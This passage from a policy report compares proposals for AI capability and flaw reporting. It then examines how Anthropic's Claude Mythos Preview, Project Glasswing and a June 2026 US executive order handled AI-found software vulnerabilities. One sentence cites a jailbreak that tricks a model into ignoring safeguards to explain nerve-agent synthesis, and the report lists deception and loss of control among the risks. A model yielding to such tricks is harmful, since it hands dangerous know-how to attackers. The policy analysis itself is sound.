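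Kolt and colleagues also questioned whether one government body should receive every report, since cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be better recipients for reports in their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues addressed this kind of objection when they argued for a central office. They said researchers who didn't know whom to tell would know where to report, everyone could use the same form, and companies would need a relationship with only one agency. They cited several precedents, including the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury office that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. They intended the office as a minimum, so a company with a contact at the health department could still call that contact directly. The practical disagreement is small because both designs leave the response to specialists.

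Kolt and colleagues proposed a stronger incentive for a voluntary system than the contracts IAPS suggested. Developers would pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as they reported in good faith. The deposit might hold a company to its promise to report even when a report would be embarrassing, but, like the contracts, it would not bind companies that didn't join.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wanted reports to start earlier. Its *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that developers identify the skills a model must have before it can do something catastrophic. These precursors would form a series of zones leading up to a "red line", where the risk becomes unacceptable. Developers would report each precursor as soon as they found it, before releasing the model. National AI safety institutes and similar bodies, such as the EU's AI Office, would receive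 the reports and guard them more closely as a model approached the line. They would alert each other if the recipient's security was good enough.

CDDC covers only the United States and may miss a danger that grows gradually. Apollo's zones address both weaknesses. However, a precursor is necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous capability. A model that cannot write working code cannot write a computer worm, but nearly every useful model can write working code. A coordinator that received a report on every precursor would get many about harmless models, and would still have to judge which combinations of precursors mattered.

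O'Brien and colleagues had partly anticipated the case for earlier reports. They expected continuous monitoring later on, and they also suggested that the reporting system consider what developers expected their planned models to be able to do. Developers could submit such a forecast before training began, when there would be no precursor to test for. But the forecast would be more likely to be wrong, and easier for a company to slant.

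*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), published through Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, summarises a proposal by 34 authors for reporting flaws found by researchers outside AI companies. A researcher who found a flaw in an AI system would fill in a standard form giving the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw and, where relevant, how often it appeared. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to everyone affected, including developers, the companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. The same flaw often appears in several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules, and could pay rewards for reports.

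The range of flaws was much wider than IAPS's list of dangers and included bad mental health advice and sexual images made without consent. That breadth implies that CDDC neglects harms people already suffer and relies too heavily on developers to find problems. The flaw centre would also set a period after which the public would learn of sensitive reports, whereas CDDC has no rule for ending secrecy. Such a period is easier to set for flaws because a developer can often fix them before it ends.

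Kraprayoon and colleagues agreed that reports of flaws and threats were important but wanted a separate process for them. That separation is hard to maintain. For example, a researcher who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards and explaining how to make a nerve agent has found both a flaw and a dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues recognised this overlap and suggested that companies could accept both kinds of report through one channel, as long as the staff who read them sent each to the right team.

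The last alternative was to let industry run the exchange. Companies in banking, energy and other sectors already share warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which are usually in the private sector. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators suggested that Congress consider one for AI. An industry-run centre could appeal to companies that distrust a government office with their test results. O'Brien and colleagues preferred a government office for such sensitive reports. They also feared that a centre for all AI risks would receive so many reports that an urgent one could go unread. The AI-ISAC in the Action Plan meets the first objection, since a government department would lead it. It only partly meets the second, because its scope is limited to security threats, and a company's discovery that its own unreleased model can design a pathogen does not obviously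 fall within that scope.

### Evidence of the proposal's influence

There is little evidence that anyone adopted CDDC, and little published criticism names it. The clearest reuse is in Mehta's 2026 paper on AI systems that companies use internally. No bill, law or agency document appears to credit the IAPS report. Laws seldom cite think tanks, so this is weak evidence that the report had no influence. The BIS rule, which appeared three months after the report, is stronger evidence because it cited outside research by Epoch AI on the size of existing models but did not mention IAPS.

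O'Brien and colleagues based their list of what a report should contain partly on an earlier version of the paper by Kolt and colleagues, and thanked Kolt for feedback. One of Kolt's co-authors worked at IAPS.

In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that CAISI or BIS could receive sensitive information about AI capabilities. That body could pass an evaluator's report of stronger hacking skills to an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security, which could reduce the risk or use the skills for defence. These are almost exactly the coordinator and defender roles that IAPS proposed, but CSET did not name IAPS as the source. It also gave more weight to openness than the IAPS researchers had, warning that too much government secrecy could cause mistrust and misunderstanding between countries.

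The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had by then adjusted its requests to the new administration. In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), sent to the White House that March, IAPS asked for one main federal contact for AI developers, to arrange voluntary testing of their models. It also wanted the government to give developers classified briefings on cyber threats, so that companies would receive warnings as well as send them. In June the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing. This closely matches IAPS's request, but the White House had received more than 10,000 responses, and the announcement doesn't show which, if any, the department followed.

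## Early warning in practice: Claude Mythos Preview and the US order of June 2026

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic had an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The situation resembled the cyber example IAPS had written two years earlier, except that the United States had no coordinator and no federal reporting requirement. Anthropic decided for itself which agencies to brief and which organisations could use the model.

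### From a leak to restricted access

Anthropic revealed the model by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them, which it blamed on human error. One file was a draft announcement that described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and included a plan to give defenders early access, so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had anything similar.

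Anthropic also briefed the government privately. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* quotes a spokesperson who said the company had described the model's full offensive and defensive abilities to senior officials before any external release. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* names two of the bodies briefed, CISA and the Commerce Department's CAISI. Neither report gives dates for the briefings, so it is unclear how much notice officials had. According to heise online, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chairman called in the heads of the largest US banks to warn them about the model. Under CDDC, the 2024 proposal, a working group would organise such warnings.

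On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Some partners had already used the model for several weeks. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

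CISA did not have access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model and that CAISI was reportedly testing it. The NSA had access even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil there had slowed its efforts to get access. CISA could learn from a briefing what the model did, but it needed access to the model to search government networks for flaws.

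CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in June, about two months after the announcement, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the White House's cyber office had not set clear rules for how the agency should use the model. Under CDDC, CISA would have led the cyber working group.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that an unauthorised group had been using the model since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. Within four weeks of the leak, both safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues relied on had failed, since the capability was public knowledge and at least one unauthorised group was using the model.

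### More flaws than anyone could fix

Glasswing found flaws quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

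Checking and patching then became the bottleneck. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and the model reported 6,202 flaws it rated serious. Human reviewers had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, and that another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

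Companies repaired their own code faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said the difference was largely because a company can change its own software directly, while an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project must report it and wait for a volunteer to fix it.

Anthropic publishes two records of its open-source work, a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The two records give different counts of fixed flaws.

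| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 (6%) | – |
| Late August | – | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 (12%) | 217 (4%) |

The May figures come from Openwall (2026), a host of security mailing lists, which quoted the dashboard at the time. The November totals come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updates. The ledger figures come from VulnCheck, a security firm. In early September, Garrity (2026) pointed out the mismatch for VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* but could not reconcile the numbers. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's new count of 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Between the two reviews,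 the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208, so at least one of them is a poor measure of how fast flaws are being fixed.

Both records leave out a large part of the programme. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *Glasswing* that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and patch flaws in their own products, those fixes do not appear in Anthropic's ledger. The 4% and 12% therefore cover only open-source software. They also count patches that maintainers have released but users may not yet have installed.

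VulnCheck also questioned whether the flaws mattered much. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the main public catalogue of flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers were known to have exploited only two of them, which could mean that the flaws were minor or that maintainers fixed them in time. The severity ratings are stronger evidence for VulnCheck's view. Where the ledger had ratings from both Anthropic's model and the software's maintainers, Garrity found that the model rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

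Of the 6,376 suspected flaws that outside firms had reviewed by November, 94.2% were real, according to Anthropic's dashboard. That rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), and maintainers have to read those reports too.

In October Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws its models had found by then. VulnCheck objected that the service moves the checking to maintainers, and reported that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Projects that sign up at least choose the extra work, but their volunteers don't gain any time to do it.

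Slow patching is becoming more dangerous. In October, Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* listed a finding that one open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic plans to shorten its secrecy period for serious flaws from the industry's usual 90 days to 30 days, starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The shorter period puts more pressure on maintainers and will expose users if the patching rate does not improve.

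### How long defenders had

Glasswing was meant to create lead time, the period between when defenders learn of a capability and when people who would misuse it gain access. Anthropic forecast that this would last six months or more. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported the company's April estimate that other AI companies would release similar models in 6 to 18 months. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) narrowed the range to 6 to 12 months for "many other AI companies", or between December 2026 and June 2027.

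The first rival probably arrived much sooner, within two months of Anthropic's announcement. In *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo for IAPS, Rosen and Covino wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly shown similar hacking abilities. Defenders still had lead time because OpenAI keeps the model on its own servers, but they now depended on the safeguards and security of two companies.

An open-weight model would remove that protection. In October Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Counting from 7 April, these estimates would put the arrival of an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and early November 2026. Mythos Preview was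 an unusually large advance, though, so matching it could take longer than these typical gaps.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that defenders had two months before a second company had something similar and roughly seven before anyone could download it. They had no lead time against the unauthorised group. Seven months is well short of the year in IAPS's example but much longer than the few weeks that Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought might be enough for defenders of important software. Mozilla's results suggest they were right about well-staffed organisations. In open-source projects, at most an eighth of the reported flaws had known patches after seven months.

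### The order of 2 June

President Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Several agencies would develop a classified benchmark to test those abilities, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August.

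A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The 30-day limit was a compromise. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

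The scheme would have given the government access before Glasswing's partners, but it might not have helped CISA, because the access goes to "the Federal Government" and the order does not specify which agencies must receive it. The NSA could have the model while CISA waited, as happened in April.

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, working with the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber director. AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse would stop different teams from scanning the same software, check the flaws they found, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. Similar work had overwhelmed Glasswing's reviewers. But the order provided no new funds for maintainers. It directed the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting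 flaws, which was already the fastest part of the process.

The agencies may not use the scheme as authority to require a licence or government approval before release. But this limit applies only to the order's section on new models and does not affect other laws. Later in June, the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a step that Defense One called an effective ban. By October, Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to approved security professionals. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the June order voluntary in form but thought it built significant institutions. Developers deciding whether to join the scheme also know that the government has stronger tools, such as export controls.

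| | CDDC, as proposed in 2024 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Developers, who must report; also outside researchers and government testers | Developers that choose to consult the government |
| Who judges the danger | The coordinator and expert agencies, using agreed thresholds | The NSA's director, using a classified benchmark |
| Coordinator | One office for all reports | The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws; no single office for capability reports |
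| Defenders | Agencies grouped by type of risk, with companies' help | Trusted partners chosen by the developer and the government |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber, deception and loss of control | Hacking |

CDDC and the June order differ most in how the process starts. CDDC would penalise a developer that kept quiet, but under the order the government can begin its 30-day period only if the developer cooperates. Anthropic wanted to warn people about Mythos Preview, so the case is weak evidence of what a reluctant company would do.

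The order's narrow scope is another weakness. It would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen unless the model could also hack, and the clearinghouse could do nothing about a disease. War on the Rocks had already noted the lack of a ready-made channel for biological threats. One defence of the order is that hacking was the immediate danger, and that advance notice is easiest to turn into protection in software. Agencies could later copy the arrangement for other risks, but they would need different experts and much longer lead times.

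### Secrecy, favoured partners and the NSA

Classifying the benchmark makes it harder for attackers to learn what the government considers dangerous, and for developers to train a model to pass. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently. Agencies share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a small company could find that its model is covered without learning exactly why.

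The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners either. Early access is valuable commercially as well as for defence, and Glasswing's launch partners included several of the world's richest technology companies. Anthropic favoured them because a flaw in their products can affect billions of people. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people an attack could affect still leaves out a small town's water company. The order partly addresses this by directing CISA to make cybersecurity tools, and covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain.

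Putting the NSA in charge of the threshold raises an old problem, because the agency both protects US networks and breaks into foreign ones. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Defense One to expect "a real equity conversation", because a flaw that Americans exploit in an adversary's network may also exist in their own infrastructure. The order allows for confidentiality rules and limits on how the government uses a model, but does not specify whether those limits would cover offensive operations, a question CDDC had also left open.

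While the White House was still considering its options, Rosen and Covino had suggested a different centre, a "central federal hub" for information about AI risks run by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and CAISI. The intelligence office would gather classified reports on foreign programmes, CAISI would handle information from companies and outside testers, and CISA and other defenders would receive warnings based on both. This would restore much of the coordinator's role in CDDC and extend it to foreign models, which the 2024 proposal barely covered. It would also move that role from a trade regulator to the intelligence community, and companies worried about offensive use might trust the intelligence community less.

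The June order gave the intelligence office no role, and involved CAISI only through consultation with its parent agency. Rosen and Covino also wanted CAISI to test models that companies use internally and may never release. The order's timetable starts from a planned release to partners, so a developer could use a covered model for its own work without triggering the timetable.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

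Some flaws that AI finds are not specific to one vendor. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. Neither result affected any system in use.

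HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and nobody had deployed it, so its designers could withdraw it, which they did the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. A comparable weakness in full AES would be far harder to handle because no maintainer could fix it with a patch. Banks, phone makers and governments would have to replace AES across billions of devices, and a coordinator would need to warn enough of them to start that work without letting the weakness leak.
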